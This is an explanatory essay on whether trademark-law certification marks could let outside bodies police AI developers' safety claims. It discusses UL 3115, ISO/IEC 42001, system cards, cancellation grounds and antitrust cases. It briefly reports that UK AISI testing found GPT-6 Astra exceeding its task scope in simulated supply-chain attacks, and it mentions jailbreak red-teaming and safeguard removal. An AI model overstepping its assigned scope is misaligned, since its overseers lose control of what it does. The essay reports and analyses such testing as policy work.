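# Certification marks as a way to police claims of AI safety

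## What a certification mark is and which AI safety claims it could police

A certification mark is a sign that one organisation owns and other companies display to show that their goods or services meet the owner's standard. Examples include the UL symbol on a toaster and the Energy Star label on a dishwasher. Gerben Law's *The Complete Guide to Protecting and Registering Certification Marks* reports that the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) has almost 8,000 live certification marks on file. The mark's owner is called the certifier, its written requirements are the certification standard, and a company with the certifier's permission to put the mark on a particular product is an authorised user.

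AI developers, the companies that train and release AI models, mostly make their safety claims without a certification mark. With each major release they publish the results of safety evaluations, which test for dangerous abilities (helping with a cyberattack, for instance) or harmful behaviour, usually in a long document called a system card. The developer writes the card, chooses most of the tests and decides which outsiders may run their own. Customers, governments and journalists then have to work out how much evidence supports words like "evaluated". A certification mark is one possible way to give somebody other than the developer some control over those words. The extent of that control depends on what trademark law allows the mark's owner to do.

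### The definition in the Lanham Act

In the United States that law is the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute of 1946, which also covers false advertising. Its definitions are in section 45, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. A certification mark there is "any word, name, symbol, or device", or a combination of them, that meets two conditions. Somebody other than the owner uses it, or else the owner genuinely intends to let somebody else use it and has applied to register it. And the point of that use is to certify something about the other person's goods or services: where they come from, what they consist of, how the maker produced them, their quality or accuracy, or "other characteristics". (A mark may also certify that members of a union did the work.)

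The phrase "other characteristics" is broad and probably covers facts about testing. USPTO's *Certification mark applications*, a guide for applicants, gives as one example of a registered mark a red tick in a green circle with the words "Certified Onions Inc" and "Chemical Residue Tested". A mark for AI models that had gone through certain safety evaluations would certify a similar kind of fact.

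Under *TMEP 1300*, a chapter of the USPTO's manual for examiners, it is improper for an owner to use its own certification mark, and the applicant's sample must show an authorised user using it. The applicant must also declare that it does not make or market the goods it certifies, except to promote the scheme. So a developer cannot register "safety evaluated" as a certification mark and print it on its own models, and a certifier that began selling models under its mark would give rivals grounds to have the registration cancelled.

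Congress added the part about intention in 1988. Before that, the definition covered only marks already in use on other people's products. Now a body that wants to certify AI models can apply to register its mark before it has certified any, but the USPTO will not register the mark until an authorised user has used it in commerce.

Software has no casing on which to print a mark, but the statute's definition of "use in commerce" allows other placements. A mark for goods normally goes on the product, its container, its tags or a display beside it. Where the nature of the goods makes that impracticable, the mark can go on documents associated with the goods or their sale. A mark for services can be displayed in selling or advertising them. An AI mark could therefore appear on a release page, in a system card, or in the menu where a customer picks a model. USPTO puts all certified goods in Class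 A and all certified services in Class B. Some developers offer models for download and others sell access over the internet, so a certifier for AI would probably want to register in both classes.

Under Section 4 of the Act, a person, nation, State or municipality may register a certification mark without having a factory or shop of its own, provided it is "exercising legitimate control over the use of the marks". Registration has the same effect as it has for a trademark, except where someone uses the mark to falsely represent that its owner or user makes or sells the goods. The certifier must control the use of the mark, but Section 4 gives it no control over the product or anything else the maker writes on the box.

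The applicant must also write a certification statement describing what the mark certifies, which USPTO prints on the registration certificate. Examiners reject broad words such as "quality" or "material" when they stand alone because they do not reveal what is being certified, according to *Certification and Collective Marks Formalities* (2009), a United States submission to the World Intellectual Property Organization. "Safety" alone seems too broad for the same reason.

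### One dishwasher, several signs

The USPTO explains the difference between a certification mark and a trademark with a dishwasher that carries both. The LG logo is a trademark. Under section 45, it identifies one maker's goods, distinguishes them from others' and indicates their source. The Energy Star label is a certification mark owned by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which neither makes nor sells dishwashers. The label means that the dishwasher met the EPA's energy-efficiency standards when tested at the authorised user's request.

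LG can put its own logo on any dishwasher, even a very inefficient one, without anyone's approval, but it cannot do that with the Energy Star label. The names "Claude" and "GPT" work like the LG logo. They identify the company behind a model and carry whatever reputation for care that company has. The USPTO will not register the same sign as both a trademark and a certification mark for the same goods, because buyers could not tell whether it identified the product's maker or showed that the product had been checked.

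Suppose LG also belonged to an association of appliance makers and printed the association's emblem on the door. That emblem would be a collective mark, which section 45 defines as a trademark or service mark used by members of a cooperative, association or other group. A collective mark can simply indicate membership. It is easy to confuse with a certification mark because the organisation behind it also has standards, but those are standards for admitting members, whereas a company can have permission to use a certification mark without joining anything. If the leading AI developers formed an association and put the association's emblem on their models, customers would learn that each developer had met the standards for membership, but not whether anyone had tested the model version they were using (one fixed release, with its particular settings and safeguards).

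LG could print "uses less energy" on the carton based on its own measurements, with no outside check. That is a self-declaration. It may be true, and LG's engineers may have tested more thoroughly than any outside laboratory would, but no second party could have refused the claim. According to *Certification Mark Pitfalls* (Heavner and Segers, 2025), written by two trademark practitioners for their profession's journal, a certification mark can be registered only if the public sees that it verifies a characteristic rather than merely asserting it. Most of what AI developers publish about safety is self-declaration in this sense, though some of it has outsiders' names attached.

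### From standard to withdrawal

Certification schemes vary a great deal in rigour, but they share a sequence of steps.

1. The certifier writes a standard that a product either meets or does not.
2. The certifier, or a laboratory it trusts, tests the product against the standard.
3. The applicant signs a licence, agreeing to the certifier's rules in return for permission to use the mark.
4. The applicant, now an authorised user, puts the mark on that product, its packaging and its advertising.
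5. The certifier enters the product in a public register, an open list of everything that may carry the mark now.
6. The certifier keeps checking after the grant, which is surveillance.
7. If a product stops meeting the standard, or its maker breaks the rules, the certifier withdraws permission and strikes the product off the register.

UL, an American safety-testing organisation, follows this sequence for electrical goods, and the EPA follows it for energy efficiency through Energy Star. The USB Implementers Forum (USB-IF), the industry body behind the USB connector, licenses its logos for devices and cables that pass its compliance tests.

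The law does not require all of this. Justia's *Certification Marks Under the Law*, a legal information page, summarizes the owner's duties under the Lanham Act as setting standards and controlling the mark's use, staying out of the market for the goods, using the mark only to certify, and applying the standards to all applicants alike. It describes the agreement, the testing and the periodic checks as the usual way to get certified. The Act does not require a certifier to keep a public register, but a scheme without one would be a poor tool for policing claims, because a buyer who saw the mark could not quickly check whether permission to use it had lapsed.

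AI developers already follow part of this sequence. They test their systems and sometimes let outsiders test them. The difficulty starts at step three, because an outside tester usually has no licence to grant or withdraw.

### What developers claim now

Many safety claims name an outside body. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on September 3, 2026, refers to jailbreak testing (attempts to get a model to drop its safeguards) by the company and by others. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a review by the technology research firm Futurum Group, names two of the model's outside testers: the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. According to the review, AISI found that Astra went beyond the scope of its task in a minority of cases, for example in simulated supply-chain attacks, even when the testers had made the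 scope explicit.

"Evaluated by AISI" is true of Astra, but a buyer who reads only those words learns nothing about how the model performed. The testing had no pass mark. AISI and Apollo did the testing, and OpenAI published the claim. Either tester could publicly contradict OpenAI, which would embarrass the company, but OpenAI does not need either's permission to keep the sentence in its card.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also includes outsiders' work in its own documents. The system card for Mythos 5.2, which the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reviews part by part in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, contains a report on the model's capabilities by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own. This report is better evidence than a self-declaration, but most readers see it in a document that Anthropic edits.

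The developer also picks the testers. In September 2026, according to people who spoke to the *Financial Times*, Anthropic withheld its previous model, Mythos 5.1, from AISI before release. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes this as the first time the institute had no part in pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the same people described concern about the decision inside the institute and the British government. Anthropic's release document for the model lists a series of "pre-deployment evaluations", and there is no particular reason to doubt that they took place. "Safety evaluated" was therefore an accurate description of Mythos 5.1 whether or not AISI was involved. A dishwasher maker can also decide not to apply for Energy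 Star, but its dishwasher is then sold without the label.

Other claims amount to "it passed our tests". In April 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards. It said its own campaigns with external red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its faults) had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak for cyberattacks. AISI was unable to run the tests that would have verified this on the final configuration. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concludes that the public had only "OpenAI's word" to go on. That is a commentator's judgement, and a fix may work even if nobody outside the company has verified it. But the judgement is hard to dispute on the narrower point of who could withdraw the claim, since OpenAI could do so and AISI, which had the expertise to check it, could not.

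Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) makes a softer safety claim. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and Anthropic says it can offer Fable to everyone because of its "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards." "Strong" is Anthropic's own assessment, and no outside body has defined the word in a way that would let it object if the safeguards got weaker.

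Developers sometimes correct their own claims, even against their own interest. Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI revised its section on alignment, meaning how far the model behaves as its makers intend. It clarified which tests it had constructed after training, and added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. A certifier would welcome that qualification in an application. But OpenAI decided whether to make it, when, and in what words, so the closest equivalent here to a certifier monitoring a product and withdrawing its mark was OpenAI's own change log.

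"Certified" would be a stronger word than any of these, because it implies that someone checked the model against a written standard and could have rejected it. Certification marks for AI are already on sale, so some companies can use the word honestly. Readers should be able to identify the certifier, read the standard, and look up the product in a register. If no certifier can be found, "certified" is a self-declaration like the others, but more misleading.

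### The symbol and the words

If a suitable certifier registered a symbol with "Safety Evaluated" printed underneath, it would have a straightforward case against a developer that copied the symbol without permission. Section 45 defines a counterfeit as a spurious mark that is identical with a registered mark or "substantially indistinguishable" from it. The certifier could also act against a former authorised user that kept displaying the symbol after permission ended. But a developer that typed "safety evaluated" into a system card would not have copied the symbol. The phrase is a descriptive term, meaning ordinary words for a feature of a product, and trademark law mostly leaves those free for everyone to use.

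Something like this has already happened with cheese. In 2015, as Heavner and Segers recount, a Swiss and a French producers' consortium applied to register the word GRUYERE in the United States as a certification mark, so that only cheese from their regions could carry it. The U.S. Dairy Export Council and two companies opposed the application. The USPTO's appeal board and then the federal courts ruled against the consortiums, finding that Americans understand the word as the name of a type of cheese, wherever it comes from. The Swiss consortium kept a logo it had registered earlier, which reads "Le Gruyère Switzerland AOC". An American dairy may therefore call its cheese gruyere, but only cheese from the Swiss region may show the logo.

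The parallel with "Gruyere" is loose, because that word names a product while "safety evaluated" describes something done to one, and different legal rules apply. If an AI mark ended up in the same position as "Gruyere", though, OpenAI and Anthropic could still describe their models as evaluated, often truthfully, without displaying the mark. The question for any such scheme is therefore whether the mark's owner can control who says "safety evaluated" or only who displays the mark.

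## Deciding what the mark certifies

Before a certifier can license a mark or take action against anyone for copying it, somebody has to write the certification statement. If the statement certifies only that a model was tested, for example, the certifier has no grounds for refusing the mark to a model that did badly.

"Safety evaluated" could stand for at least five different statements. From weakest to strongest, they are:

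1. An outside body ran a named test on the model.
2. The model met stated thresholds on the test.
3. The developer's way of managing AI risk meets a standard.
4. A product built on the model meets a standard.
5. The model is safe.

The list is ordered by how much a buyer is likely to conclude from each sentence. The order would be different if it were based on how much evidence each sentence gives about the model itself, because a company with excellent procedures can still release a model that fails every threshold.

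### The evidence, and the mistakes buyers would make

The claim that an outside body tested a model is easy to support. The certifier needs a report with the name of the test, the model version, the date and the kind of access the testers had. But most buyers who saw this claim would think the model had passed. A shopper who sees "Chemical Residue Tested" on a bag of onions (the USPTO's example) assumes that the laboratory found little residue. Buyers could misread "Evaluated by AISI", which is true of GPT-6 Astra, in the same way.

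A mark can certify that a model's test results stay within a set limit. The certifier needs to fix that limit before it sees any results, since otherwise it could choose one to fit the model. It also needs results for the version on sale, with the same safeguard settings that customers will get. Buyers might still assume that the tests covered whatever worries them, but a model can stay under every limit for help with cyberattacks and still invent legal citations. They might also treat the limit as the point where danger begins, when it is a number that a committee chose.

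A claim about the developer's management requires an auditor rather than a tester. The auditor reads policies, finds out who is responsible for what, and looks for records showing that staff follow the procedures. This is useful evidence about the company, but a buyer would wrongly infer that the auditor had examined the model.

To certify a product, the certifier has to examine all of it as people use it: the model, the instructions the product's maker gave the model, the data it can reach and the points where a person can step in. A buyer who sees the mark might conclude that the model has also passed on its own and would behave just as well in another product.

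No amount of testing would support an unqualified claim that a model is safe, because the certifier would have to rule out serious harm in every use, including uses by people trying to cause it. Robert Slone is chief scientist of UL Solutions, the company that now runs UL's testing business. In the company's *Building Trust in AI* (2026), he says that it does not call AI safe in general and judges only one product or model at a time, in the setting where people use it.

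### "Representative samplings"

The UL mark on electrical goods certifies less than most people would guess. *Board-Tech Electronic Co., Ltd. v. Eaton Electric Holdings LLC et al* (Forrest, 2017), a federal judge's opinion in a dispute between two makers of light switches, quotes two registrations of the mark. In 1964 UL registered it to indicate that "representative samplings of the products conform to the safety requirements" that UL used. The wording in the 2000 registration omits the word "safety" and refers to UL as the applicant, so the mark indicates that "representative samplings of the goods conform to the requirements of the applicant".

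So UL certifies samples, and buyers depend on the maker for the particular switch in the box. A leaflet from UL (2014) describes the mark on a product as the manufacturer's own representation that the product still complies. UL found conformance, meaning that the samples met written requirements. The leaflet gives the hazards as fire, electric shock and mechanical hazards, so a toaster that always burns the toast can still pass. The registration doesn't list the requirements, so UL can rewrite one of its standards without amending the registration. Forrest treated the registration's wording as the limit of what the mark communicates.

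Like UL's mark, an AI mark should certify only that "samplings" were tested, though these would be samplings of inputs rather than of units. Every copy of a model version is the same, so a laboratory needs to test only one. But the number of possible prompts is endless, and a laboratory that tries thousands of them may still miss one that gets past the safeguards.

### UL's marks for AI

UL Solutions (2025) launched a certification service for AI products in November 2025, days after publishing the requirements, UL 3115. UL 3115 is an Outline of Investigation, a set of criteria that UL writes itself for a technology that has no established UL Standard yet. A product that meets the criteria can earn the UL Mark, and UL Solutions' *AI Safety Certification and Stewardship Services* shows a version for AI products, the UL AI Mark.

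UL Solutions certifies the product itself. According to its *UL 3115 AI Safety Certification Services for AI-Enabled Products*, assessors look at technical matters such as robustness and risk management, ethical ones such as bias and privacy, and governance, which includes documentation and how the maker manages the product over its life. Eligible products range from fault detection in machinery to customer-service applications built on large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots).

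UL Solutions (2026) announced the first two certificates in March 2026, for an energy management system from Qcells and a smart-building platform from Omniconn. Both systems are very different from a general-purpose chatbot. The Qcells software plans how a data centre uses energy, and an operator approves each plan before it affects the equipment. Its certificate covers one "AI-based control component" of the system, according to UL Solutions' *Assessing AI Safety of Qcells’ Data Center Energy Management System Control Component*. Omniconn's certificate covers version 4.0 of its software platform, which, for instance, detects when a building's cooling is wasting energy and recommends a change, as UL Solutions' *Advancing Trust in AI-Enabled Smart Building Operations* describes. Both certificates are close to the product statement on the list above.

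It is harder to tell how UL checked. In the May 2026 interview, Slone said that UL was delivering these services "entirely through document review; physical testing is not taking place." But the Qcells case study describes an audit, demonstrations that UL witnessed, tests that Qcells performed, and stress testing. UL Solutions' *What It Takes to Build Trustworthy AI in a Rapidly Changing World* (2026) reports that a UL vice president told a forum in Seoul in July that UL 3115 is designed to evaluate how AI systems behave in real operating conditions. These accounts may be compatible, since Slone may have meant that no UL laboratory handles the product and that results from a customer's own tests count as documents. But a buyer who knows UL from toasters will picture a UL engineer trying to break the product, and in the Qcells case the customer ran at least some of the tests. A certification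 statement for AI should make clear who does the testing.

UL limits what its customers can advertise. Under UL Solutions' *Service Terms* (2026), the contract for AI safety certificates, a customer needs written permission to use the mark, and the permission is for one product. The certificate does not extend to other products that incorporate the certified one. It also does not cover hazards other than AI safety, such as the risk that an AI thermostat catches fire. If no criteria exist for a product, UL may write some, so "meets UL's requirements" can refer to requirements that UL wrote with that product in mind.

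One odd clause in the contract forbids advertising that implies UL is "endorsing or certifying the Product", or guaranteeing anything about it. Read literally, the clause bars customers from writing "UL certified", yet UL itself announced in a press release that Qcells "earned certification from UL Solutions". Presumably UL wants customers to say only that it issued a certificate of compliance with UL 3115, though few buyers would notice the difference.

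UL also sells checks on single marketing claims, under a separate UL Verified Mark. UL Solutions (2024) launched a benchmark that scores an AI system's transparency from 0 to 100. Systems that score above 50 are rated Silver (51 to 60), Gold (61 to 70), Platinum (71 to 80) or Diamond (81 and up), and the rest get no rating. The assessors look mainly at how the maker discloses and describes its training data, the system's architecture and the way users give consent, according to UL Solutions' *AI Model Transparency Marketing Claim Verification*, which names Lenovo as the first maker of AI PCs to earn Diamond. The rating is therefore largely for good disclosure, though a shopper who sees "Diamond" on an AI laptop is unlikely to read it that way. A maker could describe a badly biased dataset in full and probably do well on the training data part of the assessment.

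Lenovo was also the first AI PC maker to hold the Verified Mark for data privacy. Under UL Solutions' *AI Data Privacy Marketing Claim Verification*, a PC can qualify if either its AI models keep personal and confidential data on the machine or suitable security protects that data. A buyer who wants the data kept on the machine can't tell from the mark whether the laptop qualified on security instead.

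### Marks for the way a company works

Nemko Digital's *AI Trust Mark* page shows the widest gap between what a mark promises and what its issuer checks. Nemko, a Norwegian testing and certification group, awards the mark to products that contain AI. It mainly reviews the product's development process, covering documentation, risk management, data governance and human oversight. It does not test the model's accuracy or bias, or run a full penetration test of the product. The review usually takes four to eight weeks for a low-risk system and ten to twelve for a high-risk one. The certificate lasts two years, with annual audits.

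Nemko discloses these exclusions and says it is exploring tests of its own. But it also tells customers that certification independently verifies that their AI systems "meet the highest standards of safety, transparency, and ethical operation". An assessor can't know that without testing the systems. Buyers of a marked product see only the words "AI Trust Mark", not the exclusions or the sales copy.

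Other organisations offer similar marks. IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE CertifAIEd* programme certifies autonomous and intelligent systems against ethical criteria. The newest mark, the AIQA Certified Product Seal, dates from November 5, 2026 and comes from a firm that rates companies' AI governance. The seal's name refers to the product, although its announcement, AIQA Global's *Buyers Can't See How the AI in a Product Is Run* (2026), has a title about how the AI is run.

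The big developers hold certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures through which an organisation develops and runs AI. CEPA, a think tank, lists Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among the holders, and regards the certificate as AI's first global trust mark. It also notes that the certificate does not guarantee that ChatGPT's answers are accurate or that nobody can misuse Claude.

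The certificate also doesn't settle what the procedures should aim at. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), a report by an international working group, found that early drafts of such standards either deliberately left "responsible" AI development undefined or defined it in detail that may not match what governments or the public want. The working group asked what the systems were supposed to solve for: "is it safety? Trustworthiness? Efficiency? Profit?" Two developers with very different ideas of acceptable risk could presumably both pass an audit if each manages risk in an orderly way.

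The audit firm Schellman issued Anthropic's certificate. Anthropic (2025) fairly described it as independent validation that the company has a comprehensive framework to identify, assess and mitigate risks, and added that the certificate "underscores our commitment to AI safety". The public register entry, Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), names the company and the standard but does not name any model.

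Companies must follow strict rules when they advertise this kind of certificate. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes the standards but certifies nobody, and it forbids companies to use its logo or imply that it has certified a product. It recommends the wording "certified to" followed by the full number of the standard. Independent certifiers issue the certificates and let clients use their marks, subject to rules of their own. Bureau Veritas, a large certifier, tells clients, "Your certification mark covers your management system, not your products." If a client's web page shows the mark with several products, all the products must come from sites inside the certified system. Control Union's *Use of marks and logos* forbids clients to put a management-system mark on a product, on its packaging, or anywhere else where people might take it to mean that the product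 conforms.

These rules come partly from ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems. European Accreditation's *Question 33.10 Product References Primary Packaging* (2017) uses the example of a tomato tin. The mark may not go on the tin, but a written statement may, provided it refers to the management system and not to the tomatoes.

A model has no packaging, and the nearest equivalent isn't obvious. By analogy, a developer could probably say in a system card that it has a certified AI management system, but should not put the certifier's mark next to the model's name in a menu. Some announcements already blur the difference between certifying a management system and certifying a product. Salesforce reported that it had "achieved ISO 42001 accreditation for" three named products. (Strictly, accreditation is what a certifier gets from the body that checks certifiers.)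 Microsoft says its certificate is for Azure AI Foundry Models and Microsoft Security Copilot. This is shorthand rather than a false claim, since a company can define its management system to cover particular products. IBM's announcement avoids the problem. Gauthier and Leist, in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*, write that the certificate is for the management system of the company's Granite models. Those three or four extra words give a customer a much better chance of understanding what the auditor examined.

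### The model or the application

UL certifies products, and ISO/IEC 42001 auditors certify organisations. Most claims in developers' system cards, however, are about models. Whether certifiers should also certify models is disputed, because most people use a model only through an application that a company has built on it, such as a tutor or a customer-service assistant.

Pasfield (2025), in *Powering LLM Regulation through Data*, argues for certifying the application, because the model is only one component of it. The application company's instructions, the data it supplies and any further training it does all change what the user receives. General benchmark scores probably carry over to similar uses, but they become less reliable the further a use is from the benchmark's data. In what he calls a crude analogy, Pasfield compares testing only the model to a drug regulator examining the ingredients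 and never the drug. His main example is a mental health coach. A human practitioner needs a licence and knows how to get one, whereas a company that builds a coach on an LLM has no settled way to prove that the coach is any good.

In his proposed procedure, experts write prompts for a particular use, agree on good answers, and set a scoring guide and a pass mark. The certifier publishes some of the material so that applicants know what to expect, but it hides the real test and keeps revising it so that the questions don't leak into the training of new models. At first, experts judge every submission by hand. Later, an automated process does most of the scoring, and people audit it. One application could hold several certificates, for example as a mental health coach and as a dietary coach.

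This is persuasive for the harm Pasfield has in mind, which is bad service to a customer who trusted the product, but much less so for dangerous abilities. Somebody who wants help with a cyberattack will use the developer's own chatbot, pay for direct access to the model, or download a model, rather than go through a certified dietary coach. The drug analogy even counts against him here, because it makes sense to test an ingredient that might be poisonous. Pasfield also accepts that nobody could run a certification process for every use, and would begin with those that promise the most benefit to society.

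Certifying the model is also difficult because it is unclear where the developer's responsibility stops. The Schwartz Reisman Institute working group found no well-developed scheme for deciding who is responsible for which layer of an AI system, or whom an auditor should ask to verify a claim about a particular installation. If a tutoring application gives a child dangerous advice, the fault could be in the model, in the application company's instructions, or in a safeguard that the developer or the application company switched off.

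The model version still seems the better thing to certify if the mark is meant to police developers' claims, because those claims are about the model version. The certifier would have to specify which safeguards count as part of it. When a developer sells access over the internet, it controls the safeguards, and the certifier can test the model with them on. Pasfield notes that people can alter downloadable models after release, and thinks this makes it unrealistic to control the models fully at the training stage. A certifier should probably test a downloadable model with its safeguards removed, since users can remove them too.

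### A statement for an invented mark

Suppose a certifier wants to register a symbol with the words "Safety Evaluated" under it. Its certification statement might read:

> The certification mark, as used by persons authorized by the certifier, certifies that a laboratory independent of the developer has tested the version of the AI model named beside the mark, using the safety evaluations listed in the certifier's standard, and that the results met the standard's thresholds.

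Suppose also that the first edition of the standard includes evaluations of how much a model helps with cyberattacks, how much it helps with making biological weapons, and how well it resists jailbreaks, with a published limit for each. A developer whose model passed could show the symbol on its release page, above a line giving the model's name and version and the edition of the standard.

The weakest statement on the list, that somebody ran a test, would fit the word "evaluated" more literally, cost less, and spare the certifier from choosing limits. But buyers would take the mark to mean that the model had passed, and the certifier would be endorsing that mistake every time it licensed the mark for a model with terrible results. If the mark certifies that a model met thresholds, somebody has to set and defend them. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's working group would want governments to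 decide first what the limits are meant to achieve, because it considers standards bodies the wrong place to settle such questions.

The phrase "a laboratory independent of the developer has run" is there because of the uncertainty over UL 3115. It prevents a developer from qualifying by running the tests itself and submitting the results, even if an assessor watched. This makes the mark slower and more expensive to get, and requires developers to give outsiders real access to their models. A certifier that couldn't secure that access could weaken the phrase to "has witnessed", but should then expect the mark to impress fewer people.

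Like UL's statement, this one describes test results, so it would still be true if someone found a new jailbreak the day after the certifier granted the mark. It also doesn't cover bias, privacy, invented facts or later versions of the model. The word "safety" in the symbol will suggest more than this to some buyers, however carefully the certifier drafts the registration, because they will never read it. A short line beside the symbol naming the three hazards would help more than careful drafting.

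For companies that build on a certified model, the certifier could copy UL's rule that a certificate does not extend to a product that incorporates the certified one. A tutoring company, for example, could not put the symbol on its application. It might still want to write "built on a Safety Evaluated model", which could be true, but parents would probably conclude that somebody had evaluated the tutor. The certifier could publish approved wording, as ISO does, such as: "This tutor uses a model that carries the Safety Evaluated mark. The mark does not cover the tutor."

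## Choosing who owns the mark

The hypothetical "Safety Evaluated" mark needs an owner that can keep it registered. Certification marks come with rules that ordinary trademarks don't have, and a certifier that breaks one can lose its registration. A developer caught copying the symbol would look for a broken rule, because the certifier would have much weaker grounds to sue without the registration.

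### Four ways to lose a registration

U.S. Code's *Cancellation of registration*, the text of section 14 of the Lanham Act, gives four grounds for cancellation that apply only to certification marks. Anybody who believes the registration harms them can petition to cancel it because the certifier:

1. does not control the use of the mark, or has no legitimate way to control it;
2. makes or markets goods or services that carry the mark;
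3. lets people use the mark for purposes other than certifying; or
4. "discriminately refuses" to certify, or to go on certifying, goods or services that meet the standard.

Many objections to a registration expire after five years, but these four never do. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, can raise any of them without paying the usual fee. So can a defendant in an infringement case, as Heavner explains in *Running Like Clockwork* (2013).

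Cancellation does little for an honest applicant. Rubin (2019) points out in *Missing the (Certification) Mark* that section 14 offers no damages and no order forcing the certifier to grant the mark. If a certifier wrongly refused a developer, the developer could only ask under that section for cancellation of the mark it wanted. A developer sued for copying the mark would not hesitate to seek cancellation. The four grounds for cancellation therefore probably do more to threaten certifiers that sue than to protect companies that apply.

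The risks differ for the four likeliest owners of an AI mark:

| Possible owner | Control of use | Making or selling certified models | Uses other than certifying | Discriminatory refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | Possible through licences | Breaks the rule once its own model carries the mark | High risk: the mark would look like part of its brand | High risk: it would judge its rivals |
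| Consortium of developers | Possible through licences | Probably complies if the consortium itself sells no models | Some risk: the mark could become a membership badge | High risk: members would judge their rivals |
| Independent certifier | Possible if it can pay for checks | Complies if it sells only testing and certification | Low risk | Some risk of favouring its biggest clients |
| Government agency | Possible while it has staff and money | Complies unless it releases certified models itself | Low risk | Some risk of refusing for policy reasons |

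Control requires taking reasonable steps, which any of the four possible owners could take with enough staff. The other three grounds depend much more on who the owner is.

### Developers and their associations

A single developer can't own the mark for its own products, because the owner of a certification mark may not make or sell the goods it certifies. *The Unregulated Certification Mark(et)* (Fromer, 2017) explains that a certifier that competed with its applicants might refuse a good product because a rival made it. With AI, buyers might worry more that a developer would be too lenient with its own models. If OpenAI owned the mark, the people deciding whether a new GPT model had passed would work for the company that wanted to release it.

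The ban covers only goods "to which the certification mark is applied", so a developer could perhaps own a mark that it granted to other companies' models and never to its own. Few companies seem likely to apply for such a mark. The developer would also have to avoid reselling certified models, since the ban covers marketing as well as production. Microsoft, for example, sells access to other developers' models through its Azure cloud service, and couldn't safely do that with models carrying a mark it owned.

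An association of developers has a better chance. The closest example is the Federation of the Swiss Watch Industry, a trade association that owns the certification marks SWISS and SWISS MADE. The USPTO refused to register the brand names of Swiss Watch International, an American watchmaker, because of those marks, so the company petitioned to cancel the marks. The USPTO's appeal board rejected all the company's arguments in 2012, as Heavner recounts.

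The company argued that the Federation let members build SWISS into brand names such as SWISS ARMY. The board held that the rule against other uses covers only trademarks identical or virtually identical to the certification mark. When the company argued that the Federation had lost control of the word, the Federation produced a thick record of its policing. The company also claimed discrimination, but there was no evidence that it had formally applied or that its watches met the standard. Its real complaint was that the standard was wrong, and the board said it had no power to judge that. (The company also failed to show that the marks had become generic or that the Federation had obtained them by fraud.)

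Nobody argued that the Federation sold watches, because it made none. Its members are watchmakers, but the ban applies to the registrant. The board never had to rule on the point, so the case is encouraging for a consortium but does not settle the matter. The Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA), the big film studios' trade body, has likewise registered film ratings such as PG-13 as certification marks. Heavner expects the ban to affect few schemes, since most certifiers are trade organisations or testing laboratories.

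If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI set up a non-profit company that owned "Safety Evaluated" and sold no models, it would probably fall outside the ban too. A company funded and staffed by one developer would be easier to challenge.

The USB-IF shows why an industry might like this arrangement. Companies that make USB products founded it, and they know the technology better than most outsiders. They also have a reason to be strict, because a bad cable can damage a laptop and the buyer may blame the laptop. AI developers have some reason to be strict with each other, since one company's disaster could bring regulation for all of them. But a tight limit on how much a model may help with cyberattacks could also delay every member's next release. None of the four grounds for cancellation prevents a certifier from setting limits so loose that all its members' models already meet them. The board declined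 to judge the Swiss Federation's standard and presumably would not judge that one either.

Members should also keep the mark out of their product names. If a developer called its assistant "Safety Evaluated Chat" and a later version failed the tests, the consortium would have to make one of its own members give up a brand. Heavner warns certifiers to avoid that situation.

### When refusing approval breaks antitrust law

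A consortium that complies with the Lanham Act can still break the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, as two Supreme Court cases about safety standards show.

Radiant Burners made a gas burner for heating homes. The American Gas Association, whose members included gas utilities and rival manufacturers, tested burners and put its seal of approval on those that passed. Radiant Burners alleged that the association had refused it the seal based on tests that were not objective and were influenced by the company's competitors, and that utilities would not supply gas for burners without the seal. The lower courts dismissed the complaint, but in 1961 the Supreme Court revived it, holding that these facts, if proved, would amount to an illegal agreement.

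A burner without a seal might still sell, but it is useless if utilities refuse to supply gas for it. The utilities' role matters for AI because several large AI developers run the cloud services that smaller developers depend on, or have close ties to companies that do. If the members of a consortium agreed to host only models that carried their mark, a developer denied the mark without objective reasons would have a complaint much like Radiant Burners'.

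The other case, *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), was about an interpretation rather than a refused seal. The society, a non-profit, publishes safety codes for boilers. Hydrolevel sold a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive of its main competitor was vice-chairman of the relevant code subcommittee. He and the chairman arranged for the society to receive a question about devices like Hydrolevel's, and the chairman drafted a reply that made them sound unsafe. The competitor's salesmen showed the reply to customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable for what its volunteers had done with its apparent authority, even if it hadn't approved the scheme or gained from it.

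AI certifiers would constantly need people to interpret their standards, for example to decide whether a partial answer to a question about a pathogen counts as help, or whether a new kind of jailbreak falls within the standard. The people best able to make these decisions mostly work for developers. After Hydrolevel, a certifier that let them decide alone would risk legal liability as well as scientific error.

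### How a vague standard can exclude a rival

The rule against discriminatory refusal protects only companies that meet the standard. Fromer argues that the rule is therefore weak, because certifiers can write a standard so loosely that nobody can prove they meet it, or rewrite a clear standard so that a particular company fails. Her three examples come from food, film and watches.

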